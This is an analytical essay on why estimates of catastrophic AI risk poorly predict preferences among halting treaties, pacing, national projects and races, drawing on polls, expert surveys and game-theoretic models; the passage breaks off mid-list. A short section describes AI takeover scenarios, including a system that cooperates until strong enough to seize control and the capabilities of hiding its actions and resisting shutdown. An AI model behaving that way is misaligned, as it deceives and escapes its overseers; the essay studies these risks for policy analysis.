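# Why beliefs about catastrophic AI risk fail to predict preferences on international AI governance

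## What do estimates of catastrophic AI risk measure, and what are the policy options?

Many AI researchers and executives think that artificial intelligence could kill everyone or cause some other permanent harm on that scale, but they disagree about what governments should do together to prevent it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's AI, and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and Tesla, have both put the chance at between 10% and 20%. In October 2026 Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). Musk had told the Economist in July that even if there were a stop button "we probably shouldn't press it", because he thought the most likely outcome was abundance for all (transcript, *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

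### What a P(doom) figure measures

Each man's number is a P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Nobody can calculate it from past cases, because there are none. In *We're all going to die?*, Gunitsky (2026) applies the distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they have no cases from which to estimate them. Extinction by AI falls under uncertainty, so the percentages express how confident someone feels and look more precise than they are.

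Hinton agrees, and told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes this remark beside his estimate. In 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his October interview with the Guardian, he says he gives a number not as a prediction but to show that the danger is serious, since nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over. Musk's figure is even less firm. When the Economist's editor asked whether he stood by it, he talked about the heat death of the universe, and Il Foglio (2026) concluded that he had not withdrawn the old estimate.

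The gap between one person's 15% and another's 20% therefore means little, but larger gaps can reflect real disagreement about the risk. Two people on Scribner's list do disagree in this way. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy is listed at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. But even rough estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same thing, and often they do not.

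Estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ first in which outcomes they cover. The mathematician Timothy Gowers counts only extinction in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). So does the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). The campaign group PauseAI counts a much wider range of outcomes in its *List of p(doom) values*, including an AI takeover, a social collapse after a cyberattack, and a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population.

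A broader definition of doom can more than double one person's estimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to do so. If they do not eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that its potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, for example under an abhorrent regime or after a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Together, these outcomes have a 44% chance (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30). Alexander usually answers 20%, but he could hold the same beliefs and answer 44% if he counted both outcomes as doom.

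Estimates also differ in their time limit, which PauseAI notes that people often leave out. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who was leaving the AI company Anthropic, gave one in September 2026 when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026). Hinton told the BBC that week that 10% did not seem unreasonable. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he also said that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. A 10% chance spread evenly over fifty years is about 0.2% a year; over ten years it is about 1%. An institution that takes two decades to build is also less useful to someone who expects the danger within one.

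Outsiders have the most trouble telling whether an estimate already accounts for the policies that the person expects. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, puts the risk of doom at 40% and explains the other 60% as largely "we can pause". His estimate of the risk without a pause must therefore be well above 40%. Alexander settled on 20% before he thought a pause was realistic. He now sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a good one, and has considered lowering his estimate to about 12%. He stays at 20%, partly because he thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that were already going well, and partly because he thinks it would mostly postpone the danger.

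Researchers can settle some of this in the wording of a question. Scribner reproduces a chart of expert estimates by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland that specifies both the period, 2025 to 2030, and the policy, "under the current business path". But the outcome, "catastrophic harm", is broad enough to include harm from false information, so the estimates shouldn't be read as odds of extinction.

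### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Most people who give a high P(doom) are thinking of systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, though writers set the bar differently. Alexander sets it at 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked experts about a much harder standard, AI that beats the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Superintelligence (sometimes called ASI) is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that some experts expect it soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research would speed up its own improvement.

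Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. Amadori and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A single system might cooperate until it is strong enough to take over suddenly, or people might hand over economic, political and social functions one at a time until they have no way to take them back. According to Scribner, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems at the time could not cause loss of control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

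Estimates of catastrophic risk depend partly on whether loss of control itself counts as a catastrophe. Many who fear it think it would end in extinction or permanent subjection, and some count it as doom whatever follows. Musk does not count it as doom, since in the same July interview he said both that people will probably no longer be in control in ten years and that he expects abundance. If his P(doom) included loss of control, it would be far above 20%.

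### Four dangers behind one number

Loss of control is only one of the dangers that people include in a single estimate of catastrophic AI risk. Three others would exist even if AI did exactly what its operators wanted.

Misuse is the most familiar catastrophic risk from AI. An AI that follows instructions perfectly could help a small group make a biological or chemical weapon, or attack a country's critical infrastructure.

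Conquest by a rival state is the central fear of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world. Amadori and colleagues set out the reasoning behind this fear. Once AI does most AI research, a small lead grows by itself, since the better system also improves faster. The leader then turns the same ability to weapons: missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, say, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. At some point it can disarm everyone else at little cost. An advantage of that size, large enough to let its holder overpower or dictate to all rivals, is a decisive lead. (The usual term in the literature is "decisive strategic advantage".)

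The last danger is that whoever controls the AI seizes power, with their own fellow citizens among the victims. Alexander imagines a company, a government or a faction within one building superintelligence that obeys it alone. He worries more about a government doing this than a company. He finds the corporate version hard to believe because the chief executive would need the alignment and security staff to either join the conspiracy or fail to notice it.

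Two people who both put the risk of catastrophe at 15% can prefer different policies because they have different scenarios in mind. Someone thinking almost entirely of loss of control will welcome anything that slows every developer at once. If the other person is thinking of conquest, they will first ask whether the rival would really slow down.

### Six options for governments

The proposals on offer fall roughly into six groups.

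- A halting treaty is a binding international agreement that stops development of AI beyond a set level until developers can proceed safely.
- A pacing agreement deliberately slows the most advanced development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026, with common safety standards among companies in democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, quotes the plan and doubts its wisdom.
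- A national AGI project is an effort to build AGI that a government leads or controls. People often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
- A race to a decisive lead aims to get so far ahead that no rival can resist. A government could run it through private companies, so it does not require a national project.
- Binding rules on present harms would commit states to limit damage that does not depend on superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues discuss several candidates, among them deceptive media, impersonation and the concentration of wealth.
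- The remaining option is to have no international rules, and to leave AI to companies and national law.

Real proposals do not always fit one group. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who left research to work on AI safety, thinks an international treaty to slow AI would do far more than mathematics can. Such a treaty would pace AI development but take the legal form of a halting treaty. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (2026) that Musk proposed in July that rival companies review each other's most advanced models before release, with government as a last resort. This comes close to having no international rules, since it relies on companies rather than on agreements between states. By September he had endorsed pacing too, according to Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, so how his position is classified depends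 on the date.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are complying. In one form that Alexander describes, the United States and China would monitor each other's data centres, where companies train AI on specialised chips, to detect forbidden training. They would then hold permitted training to an agreed slow pace, so that researchers could test each generation of models before the next.

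He thinks the scheme could have an unnoticed flaw, or that national leaders might not believe in it even if it is sound. He is also less hopeful about a complete stop than about a slowdown, because better methods would eventually let small groups outside both countries' control make rapid progress with fewer resources. These doubts help explain why he estimates only a 15% chance of a well-designed pause if Washington wanted one today and opened talks with Beijing.

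The options differ in how much they need verification. A halting treaty and a pacing agreement between rivals both depend on it almost entirely, whereas a country can race without it. A belief about whether a rival would keep an agreement, or whether anyone could tell, is an example of an intervening belief, which affects which policy someone chooses given their risk estimate.

### What it would mean to predict a preference

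Here, P(doom) predicts policy preferences if someone who knows only a person's P(doom) can do better than chance at guessing which of the six options that person favours.

Some policy options are more popular than others, so testing whether risk estimates predict preferences requires a baseline. If 40 people in a group of 100 favour pacing, someone who guesses "pacing" every time will be right 40 times without seeing any estimates. Risk estimates predict preferences only if using them produces more correct guesses than that. Even then, they could leave most of the disagreement unexplained. The most important comparison is within two groups: high-risk believers, who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 10% or more, and low-risk believers, who put it at about 1% or less or think it too unlikely to guide policy.

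Evidence that people want more safety can easily be mistaken for evidence that they want a particular international arrangement. Field found that AI experts widely agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risk, but agreed little on when anyone should build AGI. The programmer Armin Ronacher read Amodei's case for pacing and shared its observations and most of its concerns, but strongly opposed it. Aschenbrenner defends a race partly on safety grounds, writing that "Every month of lead will matter for safety too", because a country that is well ahead has time to be careful. If a pollster asked whether governments should do more to make AI safe, both Aschenbrenner and supporters of a halting treaty could say yes.

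## How well do risk beliefs predict governance preferences?

People who see more danger in AI are more likely to want rules that put safety first. Their view of the danger has less influence on whether they want countries to make those rules together. The best evidence on both points comes from an experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran with 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

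### A choice experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features the researchers vary at random. The researchers can work out from these choices how much each feature matters to respondents, without having to ask them.

The packages here were eight possible proposals for regulating AI, which differed in three features. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and picked one from each pair.

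If a respondent prefers a government's national safety rules to an industry's international innovation rules, any of the three features could be the reason. But the features were combined at random, so across 256,302 proposals, safety and innovation proposals differ on average only in their aim. If respondents choose safety proposals more often, the aim must be the reason.

Respondents chose about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred government rules to company rules, and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each.

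These gaps slightly understate respondents' preferences, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim and respondents could not choose between safety and innovation. When the aims differed, respondents chose safety an estimated 61% of the time. When one proposal had international rules and the other had national rules, they chose the international one an estimated 53% of the time, only slightly more often than chance.

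The averages also hide large differences between countries. The table gives each gap in percentage points, from Lundgren and Tallberg.

| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 0 |
| South Africa | 14 | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | 5 |
| India | 3 | 5 |
| China | 1 | −4 |

In India and China, the preference for safety was too small to rule out chance. Respondents in five of the seven countries favoured international rules over national ones. The exceptions were the United States, where respondents had no clear preference, and China, where they preferred national rules. An agreement on the most advanced AI would need these two countries more than any others. Lundgren and Tallberg see a parallel with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences also follow their country's competitive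 position.

Every respondent had answered beforehand whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society, on a scale from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). People who answered 5 to 7 preferred safety over innovation by a substantially wider margin than people who answered 1 to 3. The two groups differed less on who should write the rules and on whether the rules should be national or international.

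Views on sovereignty predicted the choice between national and international rules better than views on AI did. Respondents had also said whether their country should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international rules for AI, while those who disagreed had essentially no preference. Views on sovereignty and views on AI were barely correlated, at −0.09 on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

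Lundgren and Tallberg registered two of these predictions before the survey: that perceived risk would strengthen the preference for safety, and that internationalism would strengthen the preference for international rules. Both were correct. They made no prediction about perceived risk and the level of governance, so that comparison deserves less weight.

Respondents' preference for international rules also varied with the type of danger. It was 5 points when the topic was warfare, but only about 2 when it was policing or the workplace. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because military AI has the most obvious effects across borders. If they are right, the preference depends partly on which danger someone has in mind.

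Perceived risk was a weak predictor even of whether people agreed that AI requires regulation. The correlation was 0.11, so a linear relationship with perceived risk accounts for about 1% of the variation in agreement (the correlation squared). Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.23 with internationalism, accounting for about 5% of the variation.

The 1% figure does understate the link between perceived risk and support for regulation, because the relationship is not a straight line. People in the middle of the risk scale supported regulation least. After allowing for country, age, education and other characteristics, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point support scale than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. That difference is clear, but average support was 5.3 out of 7, so both groups strongly supported regulation, one slightly more than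 the other.

Left-right ideology also made little difference to any of the three choices. Social position mattered more. Respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job preferred safety by 8.5 points less than respondents with none of these, but the two groups did not differ significantly on national versus international rules.

Many respondents did not hold these preferences strongly. They picked the first proposal in the pair 56% of the time. That advantage was about as large as the advantage of safety over innovation, and four times as large as that of international over national rules. This order effect does not bias the averages, because every feature appeared equally often in both positions. The preference for international rules was also about 3 points larger when a topic came last instead of first, a difference as large as the overall preference.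 About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger.

The biggest limitation for testing P(doom) is the risk question. Its scale runs from opportunity to risk and does not measure belief in catastrophe, so it cannot separate people with a high P(doom) from people with a low one. Someone who fears only for their job could answer 7, while someone who sees a 15% chance of extinction and expects abundance otherwise could reasonably answer 3. The policy question is just as broad, since "international" rules could mean anything from a technical standard to a treaty halting AI development, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not offer a race or a national AGI project as options.

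### Expecting extinction and supporting a pause

The best evidence that beliefs about extinction risk affect policy views comes from an older American poll. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the answers of 2,444 US adults, polled in April 2023 for the think tank Rethink Priorities. Elsey and Moss asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50. They also asked about a pause on some kinds of AI research, which an open letter had recently proposed.

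People who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were more likely to support the pause. The association held when Elsey and Moss controlled for demographics, party and respondents' other views about AI. So on at least one policy, risk beliefs helped to predict preferences.

The same belief predicted people's views on another policy less well. Elsey and Moss asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. People who expected extinction tended to say yes, but this association was not robust. People who expected AI to do more good than harm tended to oppose both policies.

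Most support for the pause also came from people who did not expect extinction. An estimated 51% of adults supported the pause, while 22% thought extinction within 50 years was at least moderately likely. Even if everyone in that 22% supported the pause, more than half of its supporters (29 of the 51 points) would be other people. Women were more likely than men to support the pause, even though they were more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people.

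Support for a pause is not the same as support for a treaty, since respondents may have imagined companies stopping voluntarily. Elsey and Moss suggest that this could explain why Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of federal regulation but not of the pause. They also warn that people may give pollsters opinions they don't really hold on unfamiliar subjects. Using a more neutral question, they found 51% support for a pause, compared with the 58% to 61% YouGov had found with its wording.

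### American polls in 2026

Public concern looks much higher than in 2023. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned in September 2026 about a potential threat from AI to human survival. The closest figure from 2023 is 46%, the share in a YouGov poll who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The questions differ, so the true rise could be smaller or larger than 27 points.

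The policies in these polls are popular even with people who are not worried. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Even if all of the worried 73% supported the standards, the other 13 points must have come from the remaining 27%, so at least 48% of the people who did not report concern supported them too. More than 90% of Americans call it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), which leaves little disagreement for risk beliefs to predict.

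Concern about survival may not drive this support. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded from the results that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.

Questions about speed divide people more. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a poll of 2,140 adults for the research centre AP-NORC. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too fast (76% versus 54%). Yet similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. They disagreed more about how much priority to give to competing with other countries.

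*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. Respondents rated each priority separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to supporting a slower pace than a treaty to halt development.

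Support for slowing AI development looks weaker when pollsters mention that other countries might pull ahead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Many of them, especially Donald Trump's voters, also wanted to keep a lead over countries including China.

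This is the most direct polling evidence that people who share a fear of catastrophe can disagree about policy. If respondents split about evenly on a slowdown, at least 13% of them must have believed that AI could destroy humanity and still opposed slowing down if it meant falling behind, even if everyone outside the 63% opposed it too. That would be about a fifth of those who believed AI could destroy humanity, and the real share could be much higher. Still, a "real possibility" could mean a 1% chance to one person and a 50% chance to another, so some of the disagreement could reflect different estimates of the risk.

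Question wording may affect poll answers as much as beliefs about risk do. When Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. Both polls set caution against competition with China, but Politico's question explicitly mentioned that slowing down could mean falling behind. A voter could pick caution in one poll and reject a slowdown in the other without changing their P(doom). The Fox News voters also disagreed about who should be in charge: 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

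People who believe AI will cause human extinction often do not treat it as an important political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% of respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

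About 2% of all voters expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, and about 4% ranked it there without expecting extinction. That is about 7% of the voters who expected extinction and about 5% of everyone else. Because these figures are rounded, the true difference could be zero. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that their opinions could then change quickly.

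### Surveys of specialists

People who work on AI risk have thought about the subject for longer than most poll respondents, so their answers should depend less on how questions are worded, but they also disagree. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, and about a third did not, even though alignment researchers mostly joined the field because they take the risk seriously. AE Studio recruited respondents mainly through posts on two online forums, so they may not represent the field.

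A more recent survey, from February 2026, asked for probabilities. Before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders in the field, attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. None was a low-risk believer, and at least three-quarters were high-risk believers.

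The attendees also said where the field should put its resources. They agreed most about human takeover with the help of AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted more work on it, though some had read memos on human takeover before they answered, which may have increased support for this work. On takeover by AI itself, the attendees leaned slightly towards less work overall, but those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

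Respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, and their most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research. So respondents wanted more political work, but their answers don't show which policy that work should promote. The organisers did not ask about treaties, national projects or a race. Someone who wants more work on relations between China and the United States might want a halting treaty, a pacing agreement or just a lower risk of war. One respondent wanted to add a slowdown or pause as a separate category and give it much more resources.

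Even with a question about treaties, a real correlation might not have shown up in this sample, because almost everyone in it believes the risk is high. Suppose a population has 100 low-risk believers, 10 of whom want a halting treaty, and 100 high-risk believers, 60 of whom want one. Guessing "no treaty" for everyone would be right 130 times. Guessing "no treaty" for the low-risk believers and "treaty" for the high-risk believers would be right 150 times, so risk beliefs do predict preferences in this population.

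Now suppose a researcher surveys only the 100 high-risk believers, and support for the treaty is 60% both among those who say 20% and among those who say 80%. The best guess is then "treaty" for everyone, which will be right 60 times whether or not the researcher knows their estimates. The researcher finds no correlation, although the same beliefs predicted preferences in the full population. This could easily happen if a risk of 5% or 10% is already enough to persuade people that governments must act.

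The example also shows that a correlation across the whole population would not tell us which high-risk believers want the treaty. Forty of the 100 do not, and we cannot identify them from their risk estimates. General polls reach people with all levels of concern but use vague questions, while specialist surveys get precise estimates from people who nearly all see a serious risk.

### Public figures with similar estimates

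The disagreement among high-risk believers is easiest to see in people who have given both a number and a policy.

| Person | Estimate | What the estimate covers | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | About 10% (September 2026) | AI kills all humans, apparently within ten years | A global body to contain AI (October 2026) |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% (not withdrawn in July 2026) | Unclear, but not loss of control alone | Rival companies review each other's models (July 2026); pacing (by September 2026) |
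| Scott Alexander | 20%, or 44% on a wider definition | AI eliminates humanity; the wider definition adds other permanent disasters | A monitored slowdown by the United States and China, rather than a complete stop |
| Joep Meindertsma | 40% | Extinction or other very bad outcomes, with no time limit | A pause |

Hinton and Musk give similar risk estimates but favour different policies, and Musk has backed two policies that are both compatible with his estimate. Meindertsma's estimate is higher than Alexander's under the narrow definition and lower under the wide one.

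The table illustrates the disagreement but does not measure it. All four people in it believe the risk is high, and they are included because they are prominent and have spoken about both the risk and the policy. Another four people with the same estimates might all want a halting treaty, and a table of them would make P(doom) look like a very good predictor of preferences.

Some campaigners do not think P(doom) estimates should decide policy. Below its list of these estimates, PauseAI tells readers that however high their own P(doom) is, they probably agree that society should not let AI companies gamble with its future.

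### How far the data support the claim

Risk beliefs help predict some governance preferences, so the general claim that they fail to do so is too strong. People who see AI as a risk prefer safety to innovation by a wider margin than others do, and in 2023 Americans who expected extinction were more likely to support a pause.

The claim holds up better for preferences about international governance. In the seven-country experiment, people's views on sovereignty predicted their support for international rules better than their views on AI did. Most of Politico's respondents thought AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split over slowing it down. But the experiment did not measure belief in catastrophe, and the Politico question did not measure how likely respondents thought catastrophe was.

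None of these surveys asked the same people both how likely they think catastrophe is and whether they prefer a treaty to halt development, a national AGI project or a race to a decisive lead. The surveys therefore can't show how well P(doom) predicts that preference. The relationship is probably weak, mainly because the same probability can be a reason for choosing any of the three.

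## How can the same probability support opposite policies?

A P(doom) usually includes a guess about what governments will do. Two people can therefore give the same figure while disagreeing widely about how dangerous AI would be under each policy, and so want different policies.

### How much a policy would change the risk

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and all think governments are as likely as not to agree on a pause. (All figures in this example and the next are illustrative.)

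| | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Ben | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Clara | 20% | 30% | 25% |

The two middle columns show conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if governments follow a given policy. Anna thinks a pause would cut the risk by 40 percentage points, so she has a strong reason to seek one. Ben expects the same risk either way, perhaps because he doubts researchers would use the extra time well, so he has no safety reason to want a pause. Clara thinks a pause would hold back careful developers while careless ones caught up, so she has a safety reason to oppose it.

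Now suppose that news from a summit persuades all three that a pause is 90% likely. Anna's overall estimate drops to 9% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 45%), while Clara's rises to 29%. Anna is no longer a high-risk believer, although she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous AI would be without a pause or how much a pause would help. A pollster who asked only for P(doom) would find that the strongest supporter of a pause had the lowest estimate of the three.

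### Weighing a race against a treaty

The risk of catastrophe under each policy does not determine the choice either, because a policy also affects who holds power if there is no catastrophe. For example, a government might either race for a decisive lead or seek a treaty with its rival to halt AI development. A treaty may hold or fail.

| | Good outcome | Rival dominates | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
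| Race | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Treaty holds | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Treaty fails | 35% | 40% | 25% |

To compare the options, someone has to put a value on each outcome. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1, catastrophe 0 and the rival's dominance 0.5. The 0.5 means they would accept the rival's dominance as readily as a coin toss between a good outcome and catastrophe.

Racing is then worth 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.675. A treaty that holds is worth 0.95, and one that fails is worth 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the treaty has a chance *p* of holding, seeking it is worth 0.55 + 0.40*p*, which is more than racing is worth when *p* is above about 31%.

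So two people who accept every number in the table will choose opposite policies if one gives the treaty a 20% chance of holding and the other gives it 45%. The threshold also changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Chance of holding that makes the treaty better |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Rival's dominance is worth 0, as bad as catastrophe | 42% |
| Rival's dominance is worth 0.9, nearly as good as a good outcome | 10% |
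| Risk of catastrophe is 50% instead of 25% | 14% |
| Risk of catastrophe is 35% after a failed treaty, but still 25% in a race | 42% |

The second and third rows differ only in the value placed on the rival's dominance. Someone who gives the treaty a 35% chance should seek it if they value that outcome at 0.5, and race if they value it at 0. Their forecast of what the treaty would do and their estimate of the danger are the same in both cases.

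The fourth row doubles the risk of catastrophe both in a race and after a failed treaty, and shrinks the other outcomes in proportion. A race then has a 40% chance of a good outcome and a 10% chance of the rival's dominance. Doubling the risk lowers how likely a treaty must be to hold before it is worth seeking, from 31% to 14%, but this changes the decision only for people whose estimate falls between those figures. Someone who gives the treaty a 5% chance of holding races at either level of risk, and someone who gives it a 50% chance seeks the treaty at either level.

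In the last row, greater danger makes racing more attractive because the extra risk appears only if the treaty fails. For example, a rival that broke the treaty might also be careless about safety. A person who raises their estimate of the risk in that case by ten percentage points will have a higher P(doom) than before, and will need to be more confident that the treaty would hold before seeking it.

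### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

The example treats the treaty's chance of holding as fixed. In practice it depends on the rival, who faces the same choice and is trying to guess what the other side will do. Game theory is the study of decisions like this, in which each side's best choice can depend on the other's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, but would rather race if the other races. (Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, and some simply call it a coordination game.)

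A prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma call for different treaties. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by breaking a treaty even when it is certain that its rival will comply, so the treaty needs penalties that remove the gain. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to break a treaty that the other is keeping, so the difficulty is convincing each side that the other is keeping it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the same probability of doom can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, depending on how bad doom is compared with winning. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes and the payoff is 0. A side that builds it alone either wins, or loses control of it and dooms everyone. If doom is *k* times as bad as winning is good, building alone has a negative expected payoff once the chance of doom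 exceeds 1/(1 + *k*), and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma.

When doom is only as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 50%. This fits the writer Hunter Ash's argument, quoted in the post, that deterrence fails unless P(doom) is well above 50%. When doom is nine times as bad, the crossover falls to 10%. Two people who both put P(doom) at 25% can therefore see different games. If one thinks doom is twice as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 33% and that person sees a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who thinks it is five times as bad has a crossover at 17% and sees a trust dilemma.

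*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, finds a similar crossover for two countries racing to AGI. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 0.5 chance of coming first, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers every shared danger from loss of control to war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller.

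If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and *x* is 25%, then accelerating alone gains a country 0.25 × 8 = 2 before the cost. A shared cost of 1 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a cost of 3 puts them in a trust dilemma. But a country has no reason to hold back alone, however large the cost, because once its rival accelerates, both countries bear *c* anyway and holding back only reduces its own chance of coming first.

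Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks an agreement. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, that threat can keep both at the baseline pace, provided that they earn more from ordinary AI progress before AGI when both are cautious than when both accelerate. The threat is weaker when AGI is more likely to arrive in the next round. Two people who agree on all the dangers may therefore disagree about cooperation because one expects AGI in two years and the other in twenty.

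The type of game also depends on whether two projects are more dangerous than one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers two parties deciding whether to start an AI that designs its own successors. Starting one benefits its owner by 1 and does expected damage *r* to each party. If the damage from two projects adds up, then:

- at *r* = 0.25, both parties start and are better off for it;
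- at *r* = 0.75, they are in a prisoner's dilemma;
- at *r* = 1.5, neither should start, whatever the other does.

The result at 1.5 changes if the damage does not add up, for example because self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does. Starting is then still a bad idea for a party acting alone, but if the other has already started, a second start adds no damage and the party may as well take the benefit, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable, where each might light candles only because the other already has. Conitzer thinks the true situation is probably somewhere between the two extremes.

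### Four worlds at one level of risk

The clearest demonstration that risk alone does not determine policy comes from a model that keeps the risk constant. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is always a 15% chance of catastrophe. Four other quantities vary:

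- The capability gap, Δ, is the leading state's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where coming second is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is the harm from catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win, which is worth 1. A state that safely comes second gets 1 − *W*, and both states get −*C* in a catastrophe.
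- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how unpredictable the race is. When it is close to 0, the more capable state almost always wins.

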